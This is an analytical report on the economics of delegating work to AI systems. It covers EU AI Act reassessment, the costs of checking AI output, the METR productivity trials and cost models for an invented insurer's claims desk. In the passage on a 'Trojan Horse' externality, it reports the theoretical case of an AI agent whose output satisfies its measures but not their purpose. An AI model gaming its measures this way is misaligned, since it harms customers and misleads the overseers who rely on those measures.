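For some systems, the law also determines when a change requires a new assessment. The EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to undergo a *conformity assessment*, which establishes that they meet the Act's strict requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the official text of the rule, a new assessment is necessary even if the current deployer continues to use the modified system. A deployer that makes the change itself takes on the provider's legal duties.

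These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes this amending regulation as applicable from July 27, 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the delays as 16 and 12 months.

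Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would also be one if the retailer retrained the tool on the past year's applications or lowered the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaced the underlying model. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

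A provider can avoid some reassessments by covering possible changes in the first assessment. If a new assessment costs $60,000 and covering one change in advance costs $10,000 (invented figures), covering it saves money on average if the chance of needing the change is more than one in six. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a provider also needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This helps providers of modular systems most, because they can more easily show which aspects are unaffected.

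Reassessing one system at a time can miss faults that arise between systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set the threshold for ward alarms. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, under a plan that its original assessment covered. Legally, that is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something different, so ward alarms may sound too late or too often, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The hospital would have to retest the whole chain to find out.

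## Do deployers underestimate these costs?

There is little direct evidence that deployers generally underestimate the costs of delegation, although a hospital, for example, could easily accept a recalibrated risk score without budgeting to retest the ward alarms that depend on it. No published study appears to compare deployers' expected spending on specifying, measuring, verifying and revising with their actual spending, or to break these costs down by the number of performance dimensions. The best evidence is about whether users of AI tools can tell how much time the tools save them.

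### Misjudging a cost, passing it on or paying to learn

Suppose the invented insurer checks almost nothing in its first year, and its agent wrongly refuses 2,000 claims. The managers may have misjudged the agent and expected only 200 wrong refusals. Or they may have expected all 2,000 and known that most of the harm would fall on policyholders who never appeal. They may also have accepted a bad first year to find out whether the agent works.

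Paying to learn can make sense even if most projects fail. In an invented example, an insurer runs a pilot that loses $200,000 but has a 30% chance of revealing an arrangement worth $1 million over the following years. If the pilot reveals nothing, the insurer stops. The pilot is worth $100,000 on average, although 70% of such pilots are cancelled.

An outsider who sees only the 2,000 refusals can't tell which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the answer. Better figures would help if the managers had misjudged the agent, but would change little if the managers already knew the figures and customers bore the loss. To find out, a researcher would need the managers' forecasts from before the launch and a record of who bore the loss from each mistake.

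### How a deployer could get the figures wrong

A pilot can't reveal problems in anything that nobody measures. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) examined how much a short demonstration misses, using six document tasks from financial services, such as reconciling accounts. Ahuja tested each task with four models, each set up in three ways, for a total of 72 combinations. Of these, 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one correct run on one case. Only 32 met a production standard, which required 99% accuracy over repeated runs, the same answer to the same input, genuine citations, and stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

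One model scored 93% across all the tasks but 32% on reconciliation. It was right about half the time when asked whether an account balanced, so a single yes-or-no demonstration had about an even chance of making it look competent. Ahuja based the production standard on one practitioner's view and did not record what any firm had expected. Low accuracy contributed to the failure in 22 of the 25 cases that passed the demonstration but failed the standard, so a larger pilot would have exposed most of them.

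Pilots can also understate how much output needs review. For tools that stated no confidence, Ahuja calculated that a reviewer who already knew where the mistakes were could have kept the remaining errors within 1% by checking 37.5% of the output, while a reviewer without that knowledge would have had to check all of it. For tools that cited sources and stated their confidence, the two figures were much closer, at 40% and 49%.

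Benchmark scores can mislead in a similar way, as METR found when maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed automated tests. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives another example. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its evaluation of professional work, it said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper estimated that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Lijo calculates that review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect.

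Deployers may also specify the easiest dimensions first and assume that the rest will cost about the same. Suppose the insurer spends $2,000 on specifying speed, $5,000 on payment accuracy and $11,000 on fraud detection (invented figures). At that average of $6,000, all seven dimensions would cost $42,000. If lawful reasons, tone, privacy and equal treatment then cost another $115,000, the total is $133,000, more than three times the estimate. This pattern is plausible but not established. An insurer that started with lawful reasons because a regulator insisted could overestimate the total instead.

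The cost of review may go unnoticed if many people each do a little of it. If 60 employees each spend 15 minutes a day checking the agent's letters, together they spend 3,300 hours over 220 working days. At an assumed $50 an hour, the insurer pays $165,000 a year for checking that isn't in any budget.

Comparing completion times can even make careless checking look like a saving. In Lijo's model, a worker searches a draft for a mistake, which takes five minutes to find on average. A mistake that gets through takes 600 minutes to correct later. Suppose the worker believes that the AI system makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does, and its true error rate is above 8.5%. The worker then spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but lets through 7.6 more mistakes per hundred tasks. Correcting those extra mistakes takes an average of 46 minutes per task, so the net loss is about 34 minutes.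 If another department corrects them, a manager who compares completion times sees only the 12 minutes saved.

Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment where an AI reviewer checked briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

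Results for people are harder to interpret. In a study that Lijo reviews, consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. They worked faster than consultants without AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have correctly judged that a mistake in an experiment would have little consequence for them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes or telling people the model's error rate.

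### What developers expected and what happened

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with its measured effect. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is now most useful as evidence about people's judgement.

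The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 62 |
| The developers, forecast | 76 |
| The developers, looking back | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. The *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to expect their own future work to go faster than similar past work did, can explain only part of this, because it concerns forecasts and the developers still believed after finishing that AI had saved them time.

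The trial provides less evidence about the cost of checking. In screen recordings, the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. Their later estimate differed from the measured time by 39 minutes. Even if they had overlooked all of this checking, it would explain less than a third of that gap. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of their prompting and waiting also produced nothing they kept.

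The size of the slowdown is uncertain too. When Lijo reanalysed the data, the slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on the average used. Because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, it is impossible to tell from the data which tasks AI helped with. The share of tasks it helped with could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though neither estimate rules out a slowdown of up to 9%.

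METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. METR did not report a new comparison of how fast developers felt they worked with how fast they actually worked, so this trial doesn't show whether they still overestimate their gains.

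In a separate survey in early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some less important work quick enough to be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that nobody would have bothered with before.

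METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It was able to examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random. The results suggest that deployers should not base their budgets on how much faster their staff feel.

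### Review, rework and cancelled projects

Field data show that much of the extra code people write with AI doesn't lead to extra releases. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) summarises a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After developers adopted autonomous agents, their commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Review and testing probably explain part of the difference, but a firm that can write code nearly three times as fast may also have no reason to release software that much more often.

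Bhati also reports on 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits. Discarded code isn't necessarily a loss, because a developer may ask for several versions and keep one. Without knowing what the developers expected, we can't tell from either study whether anyone misjudged the costs.

Extra review may fall on a few experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares contributors to open-source projects before and after the technical preview of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Commits by core contributors fell by about 30% relative to those of other contributors. (The paper gives 42.9% because it converts the coefficient with the wrong sign.) Core contributors also reviewed about 6% more proposed changes, though the evidence for this is weak. These data predate agents,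 which can produce far more code for someone to review.

More recently, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported similar complaints. One interviewee said that developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?" In the survey, 62% of developers agreed that review felt less like a chance to mentor colleagues than before, while 19% disagreed. There was only weak evidence that review interfered with their other duties more than before. A deployer that counts only reviewers' hours will miss the lost mentoring, which may matter later if fewer people learn to review well.

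There is little reliable evidence on cancelled projects. As Ahuja notes, the widely quoted rates at which company AI projects stall come from surveys rather than controlled measurement. A cancelled project may also have been a reasonable risk when it started.

Evidence on budget overruns is no better. The VibecodedThis post *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, about three times as fast as planned. The blog is a weak source, because the same post wrongly says that METR's follow-up never happened. Even if the report is right, Uber may have used AI more than planned because it was worth the money, and the budget presumably didn't include staff time spent on checking.

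Organisations do seem to watch what they pay for AI itself. Bhati cites a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology spending, in which 98% of practitioners said they managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. But AI providers' bills don't include the quarter of an hour that each employee spends checking letters.

### When someone else bears the harm

A deployer can check too little even when it knows every cost. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition makes unverified deployment "privately rational" because the deployer keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

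Suppose, using invented figures, the insurer knows that its agent wrongly refuses 2,000 of 100,000 claims a year. Each wrong refusal costs the insurer $40 in complaints and causes the customer $400 in harm beyond the unpaid claim. A $6 check on every claim would catch 80% of the wrong refusals. Checking would cost $600,000 and prevent $704,000 in harm, but only $64,000 of that would be the insurer's. The insurer would save money by not checking, even before counting the payouts it wrongly keeps.

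Catalini and colleagues call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. The agent's output satisfies the measures but not the purpose behind them, so recorded activity rises while unmeasured harm accumulates. The same thing can happen inside a firm when a worker delegates work without checking the result because the institution bears most of the loss.

Their account comes from a theoretical model and doesn't show how often deployers behave this way. Researchers could test it by comparing similar deployers before and after a change in liability. If deployers checked more once they had to compensate customers, that would suggest they had been passing costs on. If they instead checked more after learning their error rates, while liability stayed the same, they had probably misjudged those rates.

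Some deployers may also know they are testing too little but be unable to afford more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing agents comprehensively over many steps is economically infeasible for most deployers, because it costs far more than testing single answers. A small insurer in that position might launch its agent anyway if its competitors had launched theirs.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

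Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

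A deployer that shared these expectations might have overestimated the cost of checking, because it expected its agent to make more mistakes than it now does. It could also have written rules that a newer model doesn't need. But a deployer can underestimate both AI progress and the cost of review. An insurer might be surprised by how well its agent reads invoices and still have forgotten to budget for anyone to check the refusals.

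Revenue forecasts were too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Customers who keep paying presumably find AI worth its price, which counts against the idea that delegation usually loses money. But that revenue is only part of what deployers spend, and it doesn't show whether they have counted the cost of checking. Todd also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. The cost of checking could be one reason, along with slow adoption and many others.

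Some direct evidence of large gains comes from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. The changes had passed at least some checking, since the project accepted them, but the estimates don't include the time other people spent reviewing the changes.

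Deployers may also have considered checking costs when choosing what to delegate. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can usually check in seconds. If deployers had ignored the cost of checking, they would probably have adopted AI sooner for tasks that are harder to check.

### Whether cheaper execution makes checking cheaper

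The price of running AI is falling unusually fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The full analysis, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year for leading models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software.

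The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the level and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A commenter on their article expects the cost of completed real work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and paying the person who signs off the result.

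The invented claims desk shows how large that difference could be. Running the agent costs $1 a claim, and suppose a person spends $6 worth of time checking each decision. If the cost of running the agent falls 13-fold, to 8 cents, the total falls only from $7 to $6.08. Checking rises from 86% of the total to 99%, although the insurer spends no more on it than before.

Checking takes less human time if AI can do it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of code is already no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. The argument is strong for defects that agents reliably catch, but weaker where the checking agent tends to miss the same errors that the writing agent makes. Review also helps people keep track of the product, and an interviewee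 in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described it as the main way of understanding what was happening there.

More accurate systems also need less checking. In Lijo's model, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the optimal checking time by the same number of minutes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, and the stakes are high enough to justify checking any system with an error rate above 0.1%. A worker should then check for 23 minutes when the error rate is 10%, 11.5 minutes when it is 1%, and not at all when it is 0.1%. This exact pattern depends on how quickly people find mistakes, and it disappears under some of the alternatives Lijo tried. To justify stopping, the deployer also has to establish that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, which by the 3/n rule would take about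 3,000 checked outputs without a mistake.

When agents become cheaper to run, total spending on checking can rise because more work is worth delegating. If the insurer also gives the agent 50,000 customer emails a year and pays $1 to check each reply, it spends another $50,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers' capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more, and recommends making it inexpensive to challenge a claim that the work is correct. If recording the policy wording behind each refusal halved the $6 cost of a check, the insurer would save more than three times as much per claim as from the 13-fold fall in the price of running the agent.

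## When the costs exceed the benefit of delegation

Even an insurer that knew all these costs exactly would have to decide which dimensions to cover before deciding whether to delegate, because a badly chosen set of measures can use up the whole saving.

### The break-even condition

Let S be the gross saving in a year. If the deployer covers a set A of dimensions, let C(A) be what it spends on specifying, measuring, verifying and revising the work on those dimensions, and let L(A) be the loss that remains. Delegation pays if

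**S > the lowest attainable value of C(A) + L(A)**

The deployer can cover any set of dimensions, from none to all. If every dimension costs the same to cover and the loss from neglecting it doesn't depend on the others, the deployer can add dimensions in order of that loss, starting with the largest, as long as covering each one prevents more loss than it adds in cost.

In this invented example, the claims desk receives 50,000 claims a year, half as many as before. Delegation saves $29 on each, or $1.45 million in total. Each dimension costs $20,000 a year to specify and measure, and each pair of covered dimensions costs another $1,000 to test together. Handlers review 10% of claims and spend $0.50 worth of time on each dimension, which adds $2,500 a year per dimension. Covering K dimensions therefore costs

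**$22,500 × K + $1,000 × K(K − 1)/2**

Covering seven dimensions costs $178,500, about an eighth of the saving. Covering 36 costs $1.44 million, which leaves only $10,000 of the saving, and covering a 37th would produce a net loss.

| Claims a year | Cost of testing each pair | Full coverage breaks even near |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1,000 | 36 dimensions |
| 50,000 | None | 64 dimensions |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | 131 dimensions |
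| 500,000 | None | 322 dimensions |

When pair costs are included, handling ten times as many claims raises the break-even number of dimensions less than fourfold. This is because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and reviewing 10% of the claims costs ten times as much. At full coverage, an agent with 115 dimensions, the minimum for twenty tools if half of all tool pairs interact, would lose money on the smaller desk and make money on the larger one.

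### Why full coverage is the wrong benchmark

The insurer can choose which dimensions to cover, and covering all of them is usually not the cheapest choice. Suppose that neglecting the most important dimension would cost $200,000 a year, and that the loss from neglecting each further dimension is 10% smaller than the one before. Assume for now that covering a dimension prevents all of its loss. Covering the 16th dimension then prevents a loss of about $41,200 and costs $37,500. Covering the 17th would prevent about $37,100 and cost $38,500, so the insurer should stop at 16.

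If there are 36 dimensions, covering all of them leaves the insurer a net gain of $10,000 a year. Covering only 16 costs $480,000 and leaves losses of about $326,000 on the other 20, for a net gain of $644,000. With an unlimited number of dimensions, covering the same 16 would leave losses of about $371,000 and a net gain of $599,000, so with these figures delegation is profitable however many dimensions there are.

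This result depends on the losses shrinking along the list. The table compares it with cases in which every dimension matters equally.

| Yearly loss from neglecting a dimension | Dimensions worth covering | Delegation stops paying near |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 each | All | 36 dimensions |
| $30,000 each | 8 | 49 dimensions |
| $10,000 each | None | 145 dimensions |
| $200,000 for the first, then 10% less each time | 16 | Never |

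Measures also prevent only part of the loss, since they miss some faults and the insurer can't repair all the faults they catch. If covering a dimension prevents 80% of its loss, the insurer should cover 15 dimensions of the endless list, and its gain falls from $599,000 to $278,000. If it prevents only 60%, the insurer should cover 12, and it still loses $25,000 a year. An insurer can therefore lose money on a task because the measures don't work well enough, even if it can easily afford them.

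Adding one dimension at a time can give the wrong answer in two situations. First, a new measure may draw the system's effort away from unmeasured dimensions, and the insurer has to subtract the extra loss there from the measure's benefit. Second, two measures may be worthwhile only together. If a refusal is useless unless both the decision and the explanation are right, covering either one alone may prevent almost no loss, while covering both prevents $100,000 in losses and costs $46,000. The insurer then has to compare sets of dimensions.

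The insurer also needs to know how much it loses on dimensions it doesn't measure, which is harder to find out. It can get a rough idea without building a permanent measure. Having a handler read 200 of the agent's letters for tone would cost $1,200 at $6 a letter, compared with at least $22,500 a year to measure tone properly.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing delegated AI, recommends concentrating review where it improves quality most. A code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module, for example, has less time for a fragile one. The paper also proposes a separate limit on how much of each class of task the system may handle, based on the evidence that the system can do it.

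### The human desk has costs too

The insurer can't decide whether to delegate by looking only at the agent's costs and mistakes, because human handlers also misread policies and write cold letters. Many of these mistakes probably go unmeasured. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. A deployer that compares its agent with handlers who make no mistakes is therefore holding the agent to a higher standard than its staff.

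Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on the difference in total cost between the AI desk and the human desk it replaces. The insurer that covers 12 dimensions loses $25,000 a year if the human desk's only cost is $30 a claim. If the human desk also spent $150,000 a year on manuals, supervision and audits, and lost another $400,000 through mistakes, delegation would end those costs too, and the insurer would gain $525,000 a year. It can count only the costs that disappear. If the $150,000 is still spent because the same supervisors also run the motor desk, the gain is $375,000.

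To make this comparison, the insurer has to measure its human desk's performance, preferably before closing the desk. Having handlers re-decide 2,000 of the desk's closed claims would cost $60,000. If the insurer waits until the desk has closed, it can still check the payments in old files, but it may have no record of how handlers spoke to customers by phone.

Some of these costs may be lower with a person than with an AI agent. A new claims handler already knows the ordinary norms that a manual leaves out, and can lose her job for ignoring them. Her supervisor can also extend her authority gradually, from food spoiled in a power cut to house fires, as she shows good judgement. An insurer can do the same with an agent, but a new version of the underlying model makes some of the evidence from the old one unreliable.

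An AI agent's error rate is often cheaper to measure than those of human staff. Suppose the desk employs 20 handlers, who each decide 2,500 claims a year. To measure every handler's error rate as precisely as the agent's, the insurer would have to re-decide 2,000 claims per handler, or 40,000 in all, at a cost of $1.2 million. For the agent, one sample of 2,000 covers every copy that runs the same version with the same instructions. The insurer can also give the agent the same claim fifty times, change one detail and try again, and keep a complete log of what the agent read and did.

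Copies of an AI system also make the same mistakes. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that a bad email from an employee reaches one customer, while an AI system may repeat its mistake with every customer before anyone notices. Suppose a new exclusion applies to 1,000 claims, and any reader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If the 20 handlers read it independently, one will probably misread it and get about 50 claims wrong. The agent will most likely get none wrong, but it has a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong.

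The average is the same, but 1,000 unlawful refusals would look to a regulator like a general business practice. But once the insurer discovers the agent's misreading, it can search the logs for every affected claim and reopen them together. If handlers had decided the claims, it would have to find out which of them had misunderstood the exclusion.

### Delegating part of the work

A deployer can also let an AI system act freely on some cases and have people review the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a simple model of this choice. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action when people review nearly all the others. Errors can build on one another, as when a wrong date in a customer's record distorts later claims, and *β* is the strength of this effect. Then

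**cost per action = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)**

If errors don't build on one another (β = 0), the deployer should review everything when the cost of a review, *c*, is less than the harm it prevents, *h*, and nothing when it is more. In the model by Huang and colleagues, an individual worker makes a similar all-or-nothing choice about delegating. If errors do build on one another and *h* is below *c*, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 1.

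With the invented values c = $6, h = $1.80 and β = 1.5, the insurer should leave 78% of claims unreviewed, at a cost of $4.37 a claim. Reviewing everything would cost $6 a claim, and reviewing nothing would cost $4.50. Dropping review entirely would therefore save $1.50 a claim, and moving to the optimum would save only another 13 cents. The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model and doesn't estimate it from data. The formula also assumes that reviews catch every error.

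People may become less effective reviewers as they review more. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and argue that deployers need to know how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They expect that number to be smaller for critical tasks, and oversight to cost more.

Reviewing the riskiest cases achieves more than reviewing a random sample. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimated the financial loss that coding agents could cause in 1,000 real recorded runs. Their method intervened only when the expected loss it would avoid exceeded the cost of intervening. It reviewed 18.8% of the runs and limited the worst losses as effectively as a panel of AI reviewers that examined 51.3%. Because insurers don't yet have enough claims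 for AI agents, the researchers set the size of each loss using rules based on invented customers and public incidents, so the result is better evidence for targeting reviews than for any particular dollar figure.

### How much automation is worth building

The best estimates of how far partial automation is profitable come from computer vision. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI system. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, while the labour saved grows roughly in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes. The firm stops improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the labour it would save, and people do the remaining work.

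Researchers estimated the cost of accuracy by training an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task complexity, amount of data and model size. For a task with two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the human time spent on the visual part, and a medium-sized one 91%. With 500 categories, the small system could replace 35% and the medium-sized one 75%. The medium-sized system used four times as much data and five times as many training steps as the small one, and its model was 20 times as large.

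The paper bases its estimates of how accurate a system has to be on a late 2023 survey of 3,778 US adults recruited through Prolific. Respondents estimated how often employees make mistakes on a visual task and how often someone who was guessing would. The paper calls them domain experts, but they needed only two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation to take part. Each task received about ten answers on average. GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involved and how much of it was visual, and five researchers checked its estimates.

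If each firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of visual tasks, measured by the pay that goes to them. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. Only the largest firms have enough such work to justify the cost, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate none of it.

The figure rises to 96.7% if all firms in a narrowly defined industry share a system. If the whole economy shares one, which the paper treats as an upper bound, it reaches 99.6%, of which 95.8% is full automation. These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome. In this model, partial automation is mostly best for firms that can't share the cost of development.

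The model covers only computer vision, and even if firms across the economy shared systems, the visual work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all US labour pay. The cost formula includes the AI system and the remaining labour, but has no separate term for checking the system's output or for losses from its mistakes. A firm that counted these costs would automate less. The development costs are also out of date, because many deployers now rent a general model that can read photographs without special training.

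Firms that rent a model share the cost of building it, but not the cost of specifying and checking the work. Every insurer can use the same model to read a plumber's invoice, but each has to decide how many hours of delay a fraud check is worth and test whether the agent follows that decision. For these costs, the firm-level result is probably the better guide, and small deployers remain at a disadvantage.

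### Tasks that are too complex or too small

A complex task is hard to specify in advance, whether it is delegated to an AI system or to a builder. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it saves, but every change to the plans requires renegotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easier but gives the builder little reason to economise.

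In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) modelled a buyer who has to pay for a detailed design and may have to renegotiate it later. They concluded that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects. In an earlier version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), they also concluded that a buyer should make a product itself if the product is complex enough.

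Their reasoning suggests that an insurer should be wary of paying an AI vendor a fixed price per settled claim if the insurer's rules change often. The two companies would have to define "settled" in detail and renegotiate each time the policy wording changed. The insurer could make changes more freely if it paid for usage and directed the agent itself, although a vendor that charges by the token has little reason to keep the agent's output short.

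Field evidence suggests that people specify less when they have less time to do it. Warren and Huff (2012), in *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, examined 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices of the US government over 11 years. When contracting officers became busier, they used less competition and fewer fixed-price contracts, their contracts were more likely to need renegotiation, and the government paid more in total. A larger sample of defence contracts showed the same pattern, except that busier officers there used more fixed-price contracts. The evidence that hurried specifications lead to renegotiation and higher spending is therefore stronger than the evidence that busier officers choose looser payment terms.

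Those later costs can be substantial. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* finds that the expected cost of adapting is an important influence on bids for highway paving, where plans often change after the buyer has chosen a contractor. Warren and Huff cite an estimate that adapting costs 7% to 13% of the winning bid for California highway contracts.

Delegating a very small task can be wasteful for a different reason. Tomašev and colleagues define *delegation overhead* as the total cost of negotiating, drawing up the contract and verifying the result, plus the computation the delegator uses to manage these steps. If a task is below a certain level of complexity, this overhead can exceed its value. They suggest carrying out short, predictable, low-stakes tasks directly, without the full delegation procedure.

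Suppose a handler can write an unusual letter in 20 minutes. Explaining the case to the agent takes 15 minutes and checking its letter takes eight, so delegating one letter takes three minutes longer than writing it. If the same explanation covers ten letters, delegating them takes 95 minutes, while writing them would take the handler 200.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task that is too hard to verify until somebody can verify each part, and only then delegating it. The insurer could separate reading the invoice, dating the leak and applying the exclusion, and check each step. But every split creates a handover that may need its own test, and some judgements are hard to split. An investigation can be inadequate even if each step is correct, for example because a reasonable investigator would also have telephoned the plumber.

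Another option is for a person to stay involved while the agent works. In *Cost to Implement vs Cost to Verify*, Clifford (2026), a co-founder of an AI company, describes doing this with coding agents. He delegates code that is hard to write but easy to check. When code is easy to write but hard to check, he recommends taking part in every step, so that the developer understands the code by the time it is finished. He considers code that is hard both to write and to check the most dangerous to delegate, because developers are tempted to keep rerunning the agent in the hope that it succeeds, even though they can't easily tell when it has. This is one practitioner's experience, but the formulas leave out the effort a person may need to reconstruct work they didn't help with before they can check it.

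### Narrowing the task, limiting authority, sharing evaluations and buying insurance

When delegating a whole task loses money, the deployer can still change the arrangement. The table starts from the invented case in which each measure prevents 60% of the loss on its dimension. It treats all costs and losses as increases over those of the human desk, so delegating everything loses $25,000 a year compared with keeping the desk.

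| Change | Invented assumption | Dimensions worth covering | Net value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent handles all 50,000 claims | 12 | −$25,000 |
| Narrow the task | The agent takes the simplest 60% of claims, which carry 20% of the potential loss | 1 | $473,000 |
| Limit its authority | People decide the 15% of claims that the agent would refuse, which carry half of the potential loss | 7 | $370,000 |
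| Share evaluations | Ten insurers split half of the cost of specifying, measuring and testing pairs | 16 | $146,000 |
| Buy insurance | The insurer pays $1 in premiums for every $0.70 of expected loss | 15 | −$488,000 |

The ranking depends on the assumptions, but narrowing the task works well whenever a small share of claims accounts for most of the loss and the insurer can recognise those claims when they arrive, using something simple such as the amount and the type of damage. If the insurer has to investigate a claim to learn that it is difficult, much of the benefit is lost.

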